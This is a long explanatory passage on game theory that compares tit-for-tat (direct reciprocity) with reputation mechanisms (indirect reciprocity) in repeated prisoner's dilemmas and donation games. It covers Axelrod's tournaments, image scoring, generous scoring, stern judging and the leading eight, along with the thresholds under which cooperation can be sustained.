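# Tit-for-Tat and Reputation Mechanisms Compared in Repeated Social Dilemmas

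## What are tit-for-tat and reputation mechanisms, and how can they be compared?

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for two players who play the same game with each other many times. A player who follows it cooperates in the first round and in each later round copies the other player's previous move. With a reputation mechanism, people learn how someone has treated others, through gossip, a credit history or the ratings on a trading site, and use this to decide whether to help that person. Biologists and economists use the term direct reciprocity for responding to how a person has treated you, and indirect reciprocity for also responding to how that person has treated others.

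Tit-for-tat and reputation mechanisms both give self-interested people a reason to help others. A helper gives something up immediately and may get nothing back later, so a self-interested person who expects no consequences for refusing will not help. Under tit-for-tat, only the person who was refused help retaliates, whereas under a reputation mechanism strangers retaliate too. This can make the penalty much larger, but only if the strangers find out about the refusal.

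### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Most of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gets the highest payoff from defecting against a cooperator (T, for temptation), followed by mutual cooperation (R, for reward), mutual defection (P, for punishment), and cooperating against a defector (S, for sucker's payoff). A further condition, 2R > T + S, makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other.

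The donation game is a stripped-down relative. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is larger than c. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark in research on indirect reciprocity, because a one-way gift leaves direct repayment out of the picture. If both players act as donors to each other at once, each round is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, uses the game. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, yours first:

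| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

You get 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would get by both cooperating. In a game played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

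### When tit-for-tat holds two players together

When a game is repeated, defecting now can reduce a player's later payoffs. The size of that loss depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. It can represent impatience (the weight a player gives the next round relative to this one) or the chance that there will be a next round. In the two-player case here, δ is the chance that the same two players meet again.

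Suppose Ana and Ben both follow tit-for-tat. They cooperate in every round, and each expects

(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c) / (1 − δ).

Now let Ana defect once and then go back to tit-for-tat. In the round of her defection she receives b and pays nothing. In the next round Ben copies her defection while she copies his earlier cooperation, so she pays c and receives nothing. Then they swap again, and go on swapping. Her payoffs run b, −c, b, −c and so on, which comes to (b − δc) / (1 − δ²). Staying cooperative is at least as good if

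(b − c) / (1 − δ) ≥ (b − δc) / (1 − δ²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ², which equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), gives (b − c)(1 + δ) ≥ b − δc. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is δb ≥ c, or

δ ≥ c/b.

For the payoffs in the table, the threshold for δ is one third. At δ = 0.5, steady cooperation is worth 4 and the single defection about 3.3. At δ = 0.2, steady cooperation is worth 2.5 and the single defection about 2.9, so Ana should defect.

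In the donation game, each defection against a tit-for-tat player saves c now and forfeits b one round later, regardless of what happens in the other rounds. So if δb is at least c, no pattern of defections raises a player's total payoff. In other prisoner's dilemmas, the threshold can depend on the pattern. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, permanent defection stops being better than cooperating at δ = 1/2, but alternating between defection and cooperation stops being better only at δ = 2/3, so δ must be at least 2/3 to deter both.

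Above the threshold, a pair of tit-for-tat players is in Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfection is a stricter standard, which requires the strategies to remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that would never occur if both players followed them. Tit-for-tat fails this standard unless δ equals c/b exactly. If Ana defects, tit-for-tat requires Ben to retaliate, which sets off the alternating sequence. By the same arithmetic, Ben does better to overlook the defection whenever δ is above c/b.

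Not all forms of direct reciprocity share tit-for-tat's flaw. A harsher strategy, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, is subgame perfect because permanent mutual defection is itself an equilibrium. Wolitzky's survey of the economic theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), gives the general condition for strategies of this kind: the one-round gain from defecting must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in every later round. In the donation game, the gain is c and the later loss is b − c per round, so the condition is again δ ≥ c/b.

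### Where tit-for-tat came from

Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah briefly mentioned tit-for-tat in a 1965 book about experiments in which pairs of students played many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, according to the review *Game theory in biology*. The strategy became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1979 invited researchers to submit computer programs for a tournament. Fourteen programs, plus one that chose at random, each played 200 rounds against every other entry and against a copy of itself. Each round was worth 5, 3, 1 or 0 points to a player, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 apiece, and two that always defected would score 200. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fourteen programs, and it won with an average of 504 points, four more than the runner-up.

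Axelrod then published an analysis, invited new entries and ran a second tournament with 63 strategies and match lengths not disclosed to entrants in advance. Tit-for-tat won again. Its decision rule is a single line of the surviving Fortran code, which sets the next move equal to the opponent's last one. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear", where nice means never the first to defect. He and the biologist W. D. Hamilton extended this work to biology in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which argues that reciprocity can get started in an asocial world, do well among many different strategies and resist invasion once established.

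In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue that the tournaments prove less than many readers concluded (this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol). They took the scores from the first tournament but split the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Over all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit-for-tat won 11% of the time, the original runner-up 30% and the program that had come sixth about 25%. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, but there it met other nice programs and had no advantage over them. When the top eight, all of them nice, played only one another, tit-for-tat tied for last place. Its original lead came largely from two weak entries that Axelrod called kingmakers, because the ranking of the nice programs depended on how each scored against those two.

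Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored. Tit-for-tat came last with no wins, because a player that defects only in response to defection can never outscore its opponent. This objection matters less to anyone interested in cooperation, since counting wins rewards a player for lowering an opponent's score even if both end up with few points. The program that beat the most opponents, twelve, averaged only 328 points. The objection about format is more serious, and so is a third one about payoffs. In Rapoport and Chammah's experiments, cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven versions of the game, all of them proper prisoner's dilemmas.

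Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran entries working again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat, the original winner, won about 63% of the runs. Nearly all the rest went to an entry by Otto Borufsen that behaves much like tit-for-tat but has extra rules for escaping from mutual retaliation. The field also suited tit-for-tat, because many entrants had read about the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate well with it. The average rate of cooperation was 75%. In a much larger field of 272 strategies, Borufsen's entry ranked highest among Axelrod's original entries, in sixteenth place.

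Errors also hurt tit-for-tat, because one slip between two tit-for-tat players is enough to start the alternating sequence derived above. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of coming out as its opposite, cooperation among the original entries fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Generous tit-for-tat breaks the alternating sequence by forgiving a defection with a fixed probability. Even without noise, a version that forgives one defection in three finished just ahead of plain tit-for-tat when the researchers added entries from a later tournament to Axelrod's field.

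None of this tests the condition δ ≥ c/b, because Axelrod announced a 0.346% chance that a game would end after any given move, which puts δ above 0.996, far above any threshold at issue. His tournaments tested which strategy earns the most against a mix of other strategies when games are likely to be long, not whether two people can sustain cooperation when they may never meet again.

### Reputation: three people who never meet twice

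Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each meet the other two exactly once. On Monday Ana can help Ben, on Tuesday Carla can help Ana, and on Wednesday Ben can help Carla. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Tit-for-tat gives Ana no reason to help, because Ben will never have a chance to return the help. The other two are in the same position. If all three refuse, they each gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if they had all helped.

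Now suppose everyone hears what happened on the earlier days and helps only people who have not refused anyone. Ana loses 1 by helping on Monday, but her help brings her 3 from Carla on Tuesday. Carla's help in turn brings her 3 from Ben. Ben has already had his benefit, so he has a reason to help on Wednesday only if he expects to need people who will hear about it. A reputation mechanism therefore needs a future just as tit-for-tat does, but here δ describes a person rather than a pair. It is the chance that the person will have further dealings with anyone who can see the record.

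Online markets work on this principle. On eBay, a buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and never trade again. A cheated buyer leaves a bad rating, and, as Wolitzky notes, later customers punish the seller by going elsewhere.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), an early formal treatment, extends the theory of repeated games from fixed pairs to people who change partners. When someone defects against one person, others impose sanctions. Kandori proved that if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a systematic rule updates it, self-interested people can sustain any outcome that benefits them all.

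In biology, the starting point is *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998). In its model, people meet in random pairs to play the donation game, one as donor and the other as recipient. Everyone starts with a score of zero. Under a rule called image scoring, a donor gains a point for helping (cooperating) and loses one for refusing (defecting), whatever the recipient's score. The recipient's score does not change. Each player's strategy is a threshold k, and a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k.

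In a simplified version with only two scores, good and bad, Nowak and Sigmund worked out when people who help only those in good standing can hold off people who never help. The requirement is

q > c/b,

where q is the probability of knowing the other person's score. (People also need enough rounds for the score to matter.) The ratio is the one from the tit-for-tat condition, but the quantity that has to exceed it has changed, from the chance of meeting the same partner again to the chance of knowing about a new one. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the score of more than one recipient in three.

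Image scoring is unstable partly because it penalizes people for punishing those who refuse to help. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben, and Carla, having heard about it, refuses to help Ana. Image scoring uses a first-order record, which lists only a person's actions, so Ben cannot tell from it whether Carla was being mean or punishing Ana. Carla loses a point even though her refusal helped keep the system going. A higher-order record also includes whom she refused and what standing that person had.

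A rating protocol can avoid this. *Information Sharing in Networks of Strategic Agents* (Xu, Song and van der Schaar, 2013) defines one as a set of ratings, a recommended action towards people with each rating, and a rule for updating people's ratings based on whether they followed the recommendation. With two ratings, the recommendation might be to help anyone rated high and refuse anyone rated low. Someone who disobeys drops to the low rating with a certain probability, and someone with a low rating who obeys returns to the high rating with another probability. Carla keeps her rating when she refuses Ana because she followed the recommendation.

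Those probabilities allow offenders to be forgiven, which matters when the record can be wrong. If the record were always right, permanent demotion would be the best deterrent. Xu and colleagues point out that with occasional mistakes, the same rule eventually stops all helping, because sooner or later an error permanently demotes each person.

### Four tests for the comparison

Mechanisms can be compared by whether they can sustain cooperation among self-interested people at all. Economists test this by looking for equilibria when players are free to choose any strategy. Evolutionary biologists, as Wolitzky observes, more often pit a few fixed strategies against one another and see which spreads. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about the same mechanism, since a strategy that does well against three rivals may lose to one left out of the comparison. A proof that a cooperative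 equilibrium exists, on the other hand, does not explain how a population of defectors would reach it.

Two mechanisms can both sustain some cooperation but differ in how much welfare they produce. Social welfare here means the sum of all players' payoffs, averaged over time. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare, which obedient players could reach, divided by the welfare the mechanism achieves with self-interested players. A value of 1 means no loss. In the table above, two players who always cooperate produce 4 per round between them. If a slip leaves them taking turns defecting, they produce 2, for a ratio of 2. If they fall into permanent defection, they produce nothing and the ratio has no upper limit. In other work, the term often refers to the worst equilibrium of a game. Permanent defection is always an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma, so under that definition the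 ratio would have no upper limit for any mechanism. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring a given protocol, which has only one equilibrium in their model.

The two mechanisms differ most plainly in the information they need. Tit-for-tat players must recognise each partner and remember that partner's last move towards them. A reputation mechanism requires someone to observe what happens between other people, store it and pass it on. People must also agree on what the record means, which is not guaranteed. In a fuller version of their model, Nowak and Sigmund let only a few onlookers see each act, so each person keeps a private list of scores, and the same individual can be in good standing with one neighbour and in bad standing with another.

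The last comparison is how well each mechanism handles errors, cheating and changes in the network. Observation error, written ε, is the probability that someone perceives or records an action as its opposite. Under tit-for-tat, such an error damages one relationship, possibly for a long time. An error in a shared record deprives its victim of help from everyone who reads it, though a good update rule can repair the damage quickly. False reports about others don't influence a tit-for-tat player, who relies only on personal experience, but they can corrupt a shared record. Shared records are also open to whitewashing, which means escaping a bad record by returning under a new name. Networks change as people move and new members join, and some members have only one or two neighbours. Newcomers have no history with anyone, so a tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating with them and risks being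 exploited for one round, while the users of a rating scheme have to decide what rating a newcomer deserves.

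## How often must the same people meet for each to sustain cooperation?

The ratio c/b sets the threshold for both tit-for-tat and image scoring, but the thresholds come from separate models, so they do not show which mechanism needs fewer meetings between the same people. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) studied that question in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, which models a single population whose members can use either mechanism.

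### One model for both mechanisms

In each round, two randomly chosen members of a population of n play the donation game, deciding simultaneously whether to cooperate. The two players see each other's moves correctly. Everyone else watches too, but an onlooker mistakes cooperation for defection, or the reverse, with probability ε. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability.

Each person keeps a private label, good or bad, for every other person and cooperates only with the good ones. A strategy consists of four numbers, (y, p, q, λ):

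- y is the chance of labelling someone good before seeing them do anything.
- p is the chance of labelling someone good after they cooperate.
- q is the chance of labelling someone good after they defect.
- λ is the chance of updating a person's label after watching them play with someone else. People always update it after their own games.

If λ is 0, people rely entirely on how others have treated them, which is direct reciprocity, and tit-for-tat is the strategy (1, 1, 0, 0). If λ is 1, all of a person's games count equally, whoever the partner was, and the same rule becomes (1, 1, 0, 1), a simplified form of image scoring in which only the latest action matters. Onlookers make mistakes independently, so two people can disagree about whether a third is good.

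δ is the chance that two people who have just played each other will play again. In a large population, δ can be small even if everyone plays many games. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so for each pair to expect one more meeting (δ = 0.5), the population must expect 1,225 more rounds in total.

### How much to forgive

Suppose Ben plays generous tit-for-tat against Ana, forgiving each defection with probability q. If she cooperates, she pays c and raises the chance that Ben cooperates at their next meeting from q to 1. That meeting happens with probability δ, and Ben's cooperation is worth b to her. She breaks even if

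δ(1 − q)b = c, or q = 1 − c/(δb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, Ben forgives one defection in three. If Ana always cooperates, she can expect a total of 4, as in the earlier calculation for tit-for-tat. If she always defects, she gets 3 in the first round and an average of 1 in each later round. She can expect one later round, so her total is again 4. Any mixture of the two also gives her 4, because each time she cooperates she loses 1 in that round and adds 1 to her expected payoff from the next.

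A strategy that fixes the other player's payoff is called an equalizer. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund described such strategies in 1997. Press and Dyson later studied a wider family, the zero-determinant strategies, which let one player impose a linear relation between the two players' payoffs.

Equalizers make it easy to prove that an equilibrium exists. If everyone else uses one, Ana cannot gain by deviating, no matter how complicated her strategy is or how much of the past she remembers. This is stronger than showing that a strategy resists a list of chosen rivals. Generous tit-for-tat is also subgame perfect, unlike tit-for-tat. Ana is indifferent after every history, so she has no reason to abandon the rule when it requires her to retaliate.

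Schmid and colleagues found a counterpart for reputation, which they call generous scoring. It follows the same rule but applies it to everything people see a person do. The break-even calculation changes in two ways. Ana's next partner can now be anyone, so what matters is the chance δ′ that she will play again at all. With n − 1 possible partners,

δ′ = (n − 1)δ / (1 + (n − 2)δ).

Her next partner has also probably seen her last move only as an onlooker. An onlooker records cooperation correctly with probability 1 − ε and mistakes defection for cooperation with probability ε, so cooperating raises the chance of a cooperative record by only 1 − 2ε. One time in n − 1, the next partner is the same person as before, who saw the move correctly. Averaging over all possible partners and solving for q gives the formula in the paper:

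q = 1 − [(1 + (n − 2)δ) / (1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε))] × c/(δb).

Generous scoring works with a first-order record, which many researchers had thought inadequate. Under image scoring, Carla harmed her own standing by refusing to help Ana, even though Ana deserved the refusal. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), explains how forgiveness removes this problem. Carla can still lose her good label by refusing, but others overlook refusals often enough that her expected loss equals what she saved by not helping. She can therefore punish Ana at no net loss, even without a higher-order record showing that the refusal was justified.

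Generous scorers should forgive less when their information is less accurate. With n = 50, b = 1.8, c = 1 and δ = 0.3, they should overlook about 42% of defections if onlookers never make mistakes, but only 28% if onlookers misread one action in ten. Errors weaken the link between how people behave and how others treat them, so punishment has to be harsher to compensate, even though errors also give more people bad labels they don't deserve.

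Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, found a wider family of equalizers in a large population where everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Generous scoring in this setting has q = 1 − c/((1 − 2μ)b), where μ is the chance that the shared record assigns the wrong reputation. If people help only those in good standing, the rule can treat recipients differently, as long as cooperating with any recipient raises the chance of a good reputation by c/((1 − 2μ)b) compared with defecting.

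### The two thresholds

A probability cannot be negative. If the formula for q gives a number below zero, even unforgiving punishment is too weak to make cooperation worthwhile. Setting q to zero therefore gives the lowest δ at which each mechanism can work:

- direct reciprocity: δ ≥ c/b
- indirect reciprocity: δ ≥ c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

Schmid and colleagues illustrate these conditions with n = 50, b = 1.8 and c = 1. Direct reciprocity needs a δ of at least 0.56. Indirect reciprocity needs only 0.025 without errors, 0.044 if ε = 0.1 and 0.18 if ε = 0.2.

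Without errors, direct and indirect reciprocity can each sustain cooperation only if a person can expect at least c/(b − c) further games, or 1.25 in this example. These games must be with the same partner for direct reciprocity but can be with anyone for indirect reciprocity. The whole population must therefore expect about 1,530 further rounds for direct reciprocity and about 31 for indirect reciprocity.

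When there are no errors, more complex strategies cannot sustain cooperation below both thresholds either, because even the harshest punishment, never cooperating with a defector again, is too weak. Schmid and colleagues prove more generally that, as errors become rare, no equilibrium can sustain full cooperation if neither generous tit-for-tat nor generous scoring can.

Indirect reciprocity loses its advantage when (1 − 2ε)b falls to c, which happens at ε = (1 − c/b)/2, or about 0.22 in the example. Just above that error rate it needs more frequent meetings than direct reciprocity does, and from about 0.227 it cannot work at any δ. The two thresholds divide the possible combinations of δ and ε into four regions, and the example has one combination from each:

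| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.3 | Only indirect reciprocity works | Neither works |
| δ = 0.7 | Both work | Only direct reciprocity works |

Schmid and colleagues count a strategy as cooperative if everyone who uses it cooperates fully in the limit of rare errors, but generous scorers cooperate less than fully whenever onlookers make mistakes. Their formula gives an average cooperation rate of about 85% in this example at ε = 0.1 and 60% at ε = 0.2, for any δ above the threshold. Generous tit-for-tat players cooperate all the time, because in this version of the model they never misread their own partners.

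That assumption is also the only reason there is a region where direct reciprocity works alone. If people misread their own partners as often as they misread others, the threshold for direct reciprocity rises to c/((1 − 2ε)b), and the threshold for indirect reciprocity becomes c/((n − 1)(1 − 2ε)b − (n − 2)c). At ε = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.69 and 0.044. Errors then weaken both mechanisms by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, and a person is always at least as likely to play someone again as to play one particular partner again. So indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation wherever direct reciprocity can, and both stop working at the same error rate. The truth is probably between these two versions because, as Schmid notes, people have more reason to trust what happened to them than what they saw happen to others.

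### Partial information and other kinds of error

Everyone in the basic model sees every game, which is hard to believe of a large population. Schmid also worked out the threshold when people see only a fraction ν of other people's games:

δ ≥ c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)ν).

In the example without errors, the threshold for indirect reciprocity rises from 0.025 to 0.18 when people see only one game in ten, and to 0.46 when they see one in a hundred. Both are still below the threshold of 0.56 for direct reciprocity. Sparse information can therefore only reduce the advantage of reputation, while inaccurate information can reverse it.

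For a given ν, the threshold falls as n grows, but the formula depends on the product (n − 2)ν. A population of 500 in which people see a tenth of the games therefore has almost the same threshold as a population of 50 in which they see all of them.

People can also do the opposite of what they intended. If this happens with probability e, both thresholds change as though the benefit had fallen from b to (1 − 2e)b. Misperceptions can also be one-sided, for instance if people hide their defections but nobody mistakes cooperation for defection. Indirect reciprocity can then tolerate a higher error rate, because only one kind of action is misread. In the example, indirect reciprocity becomes impossible once onlookers mistake more than about 45% of defections for cooperation.

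In this model, combining personal experience with some of what one learns about others never makes cooperation possible where using all or none of that information would not. Paying attention to a fraction λ of other people's games has the same effect on the threshold as seeing only that fraction, so λ takes the place of ν in the formula. Using all the outside information gives the lowest threshold if it is accurate enough to help, and ignoring it does if it is not. Intermediate values of λ always give a threshold between the two. This conclusion depends on people treating each piece of information separately. The model doesn't include, for example, someone who consults a partner's reputation before the first meeting and relies on experience after that.

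Even the generous scorers in the model count their own games, giving them the same weight as any others. Schmid checked whether this matters by requiring people who use indirect reciprocity to disregard their own games. In the example without errors, the threshold stays at about 0.025.

### From the donation game to other social dilemmas

All these results rely on cooperation costing c whatever the other player does, which is a special feature of the donation game. In Axelrod's tournaments, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player gained 2 by defecting against a cooperator but only 1 by defecting against a defector. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, asked whether cooperation can survive in games like this.

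Under one definition, a social dilemma meets three conditions: players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each always prefers the other to cooperate, and when one cooperates and the other defects, the defector does better. This covers every prisoner's dilemma and some milder conflicts, such as the stag hunt and the hawk-dove game. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but risky if the other player might defect. In the hawk-dove game, each player wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects.

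Generous scoring is no longer an equilibrium in these games. It is a reactive strategy, so it responds only to what the other person did in their last relevant game. Hübner and colleagues prove that no reactive strategy that responds to third-party information can be an equilibrium in a game without the special feature of the donation game, if there are more than two players and some errors. Even a slight change to the donation game's payoffs destroys the equilibrium.

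The proof constructs deviations that do better than following the rule. The deviator remembers a sequence of games involving several people. For two versions of this sequence that differ in a single move, the deviator cooperates slightly more often than the rule requires after one and slightly less often after the other. This would gain nothing in the donation game, but in other games the payoffs depend on whether both players cooperate in the same round or in different ones, and at least one of the deviations exploits this.

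A memory-1 strategy solves the problem by taking account of both moves in the other person's last relevant game. For Axelrod's payoffs, with 50 players, λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99 and one observation in a thousand mistaken, Hübner and colleagues calculated an equalizer that responds as follows:

| What the other person did in that game | Chance of cooperating with them |
|---|---|
| Cooperated, with a cooperator or a defector | 100% |
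| Defected against a cooperator | 33% |
| Defected against a defector | 67% |

Defecting against a cooperator gains twice as much as defecting against a defector, and the memory-1 strategy punishes it twice as often. A reactive strategy punishes all defections with the same probability, so it cannot offset both gains. The memory-1 strategy requires a record of what both players in a game did, but it doesn't require the standing of the defector's opponent.

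With no errors, the threshold for such an equalizer under Axelrod's payoffs is δ = 1/2 for direct reciprocity, lower than the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs to deter alternating defection in the same game. For indirect reciprocity with 50 players, the threshold is 0.02. In the donation game, the extra memory does not lower the threshold, because memory-1 equalizers exist under the same conditions as reactive ones.

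Combining these results, Hübner and colleagues conclude that full cooperation can be an equilibrium in every pairwise social dilemma, using direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity or any mixture, if δ is high enough and errors are rare enough. In the stag hunt, no equalizer can guarantee a partner the payoff from mutual cooperation, because the partner can always do worse by defecting. But always cooperating is already an equilibrium there, so no equalizer is needed.

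Some of the strategies behind this result would make odd social norms. The equalizer calculated for one hawk-dove game always cooperates with someone who defected against a defector, but only half the time with someone who cooperated with a defector. In that game, cooperating with a defector is in a player's own interest, so an equalizer has to penalize it. The strategy proves that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it is hard to imagine people adopting it.

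### Other equilibria and drift

Universal defection remains an equilibrium for every value of δ and ε. If everyone labels everyone else bad regardless of what they do, a player who cooperates loses c and is treated no better for it. Raising δ above the threshold adds a cooperative equilibrium but doesn't remove this one, and a single generous player among defectors only lowers their own payoff.

The cooperative equilibrium can also break down, because an equalizer doesn't make deviators worse off. In a population of generous tit-for-tat players, people who always cooperate earn as much as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, defectors can exploit them. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore classify equalizers as Nash equilibria but not as evolutionarily stable, which would require rare deviators to do worse than the rest of the population.

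A range of generosity levels can sustain cooperation. With direct reciprocity and no misreading of partners, any q below the equalizer's value also gives a cooperative equilibrium, and plain tit-for-tat is one of these. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, found a similar pattern when people also pass on to others the treatment they have received. If an equalizer exists for a given mixture of direct repayment and passing on, it is the most generous cooperative equilibrium. If people forgive more than that, defecting becomes the best reply.

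These strategies can appear without anyone calculating the right amount of forgiveness. In simulations by Schmid and colleagues, players who copied successful others and occasionally experimented often arrived at similar strategies. Schmid suggests that temporary incentives to cooperate might be needed where a population has difficulty reaching such strategies. Below the thresholds, these incentives would have no lasting effect, because defecting would become advantageous again as soon as they ended.

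## What must a reputation record contain, and how accurate must it be?

Tit-for-tat players need to remember only a partner's last move. Image scoring seems to need little more, since a donor just checks whether the recipient has been helping people. Yet tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation between two players, while cooperation under image scoring tends to break down. Shi, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Model of Direct and Indirect Reciprocity in Multichannel Games* that the best-known strategies of direct reciprocity respond to a single outcome, but studies of indirect reciprocity have found that people need more information than that to keep cooperating.

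### Why image scoring breaks down

Suppose only a person's latest act counts towards their score, with b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Ana has refused to help Ben, so her score is bad. She then asks Carla, whose score is good. If Carla helps, she loses 1 and keeps her good score. If she refuses, she saves 1 but gets a bad score. If she then needs help before she can restore her score, the person she asks will refuse, and she will lose 3. Let s be the chance of this happening. Refusing Ana saves Carla c but loses her sb on average, so she does better by helping whenever sb is greater than c.

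But sb > c is also the condition for helping someone with a good score. Carla should help everyone if sb exceeds c and nobody if it falls short. Image scoring relies on people helping those with good scores and refusing those with bad ones, but Carla never gains by doing that. And if nobody refuses people with bad scores, a bad score has no consequences and there is no reason to help anyone.

In evolutionary models, cooperation breaks down in two stages. First, people who help everyone do better than discriminators, who help only people with good scores, and so replace them (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011, *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*). Defectors can then exploit the unconditional helpers. This weakness shows only when people make mistakes, because otherwise nobody in a population of discriminators would have a bad score. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*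 (2026) cites work by Leimar and Hammerstein and by Panchanathan and Boyd showing that image scoring cannot stabilize cooperation once people sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

Tit-for-tat has a similar flaw. Ben can lose by punishing Ana's defection, because she then punishes him. But Ana took part in both rounds, so she knows that her defection came first. A pair could therefore adopt a rule that excuses retaliation without needing more information. The strangers who judge Carla were not involved, so they can excuse her refusal only if the record includes what Ana had done.

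Generous scoring can work with a first-order record, but only by making Carla indifferent between punishing Ana and helping her, so Carla has no positive reason to punish.

### Standing, stern judging and the leading eight

A second-order record adds the recipient's reputation to the donor's action. Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, compare five rules for turning this information into a new reputation for the donor:

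| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Staying | Good | Bad | No change | No change |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

The rules differ only in how people judge someone who deals with a bad person. Under simple standing, Carla can refuse Ana, save 1 and remain good. Under stern judging she has to refuse, because helping Ana would make her bad. Shunning also gives her a reason to refuse, but she becomes bad whatever she does, so bad reputations spread to anyone who meets a bad person.

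Unconditional helpers stay good under simple standing, so they can multiply by chance and make it easier for defectors to invade. Under stern judging, they become bad as soon as they help a bad person. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) calculates how often people help under each of the 16 possible second-order rules, 10 of which are distinct, in small populations with public reputations. With b = 5, c = 1 and 8% of intended help failing, stern judging gave the most cooperation at every population size. Simple standing came next and caught up as populations grew. Shunning reduced cooperation by labelling many people bad, and image scoring usually gave the least of the four.

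Some mistakes helped simple standing. When nobody has a bad reputation, a discriminator and an unconditional helper behave identically. When an occasional mistake gives someone a bad reputation, the discriminator keeps the payoff it would have lost by helping that person, which gives it an edge over the unconditional helper. Under stern judging, the populations spent about half their time in a state where everyone was "bad" and helped only "bad" people. They cooperated just as much in that state, because the rule works equally well with the two labels swapped.

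A third-order record also includes the donor's own previous reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all such rules in 2004. The donor's label, the recipient's label and the donor's action each have two possible values, so there are eight situations to judge and 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging them. The donor's behaviour can also depend on both labels, which allows 2⁴ = 16 ways of behaving and makes 4,096 combinations. Eight of these, now called the leading eight, kept cooperation high and stable. Shi and colleagues note that none of the eight is first-order. Two, simple standing and stern judging, are second-order, and the other six are third-order.

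Under all eight rules, helping a good person earns a good reputation, refusing to help a good person earns a bad reputation, and a good person who refuses to help a bad person remains good. The rules differ in how people judge a good person who helps a bad person, a bad person who helps another bad person, and a bad person who refuses to help another bad person. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives the eight rules.

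This search assumed that everyone's reputation was known. Nakamura and Masuda added a third category, unknown, and tested all 512 combinations of 64 judging rules and 8 ways of behaving. When the donor and the observer either both know the recipient's reputation or both don't, cooperation survives under only three judging rules. Under all three, donors help people who are good or unknown, and observers judge anyone who refuses an unknown person as bad. Otherwise, donors could refuse unknown people without harming their own reputations. The chance of knowing a reputation must exceed c/b, as in Nowak and Sigmund's simpler model.

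### When a list of a person's own actions is enough

Higher-order records require a lot of information. To judge Carla's refusal, people need to know Ana's standing, which depends on Ben's standing when Ana refused him, which depends on someone else's, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) object to both traditional approaches because image scoring does not provide robust incentives and standing is not robust to problems with information.

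Kandori's labels avoid the long chain of enquiry because a label sums up everything that matters about a person's past. In his simplest scheme, anyone who defects gets the lowest label forever, and all future partners punish them. *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2015) contrasts this scheme with a later result by Satoru Takahashi (2010), who showed that cooperation is possible if players can see only their current partner's past actions. Both results assume that the information contains no errors.

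In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (2019), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky asked when first-order records can support a strict equilibrium, in which anyone who departs from their strategy does worse. This requirement rules out solutions like generous scoring, which rely on players being indifferent between actions. In their model, players in a large population meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Players eventually leave, and newcomers replace them.

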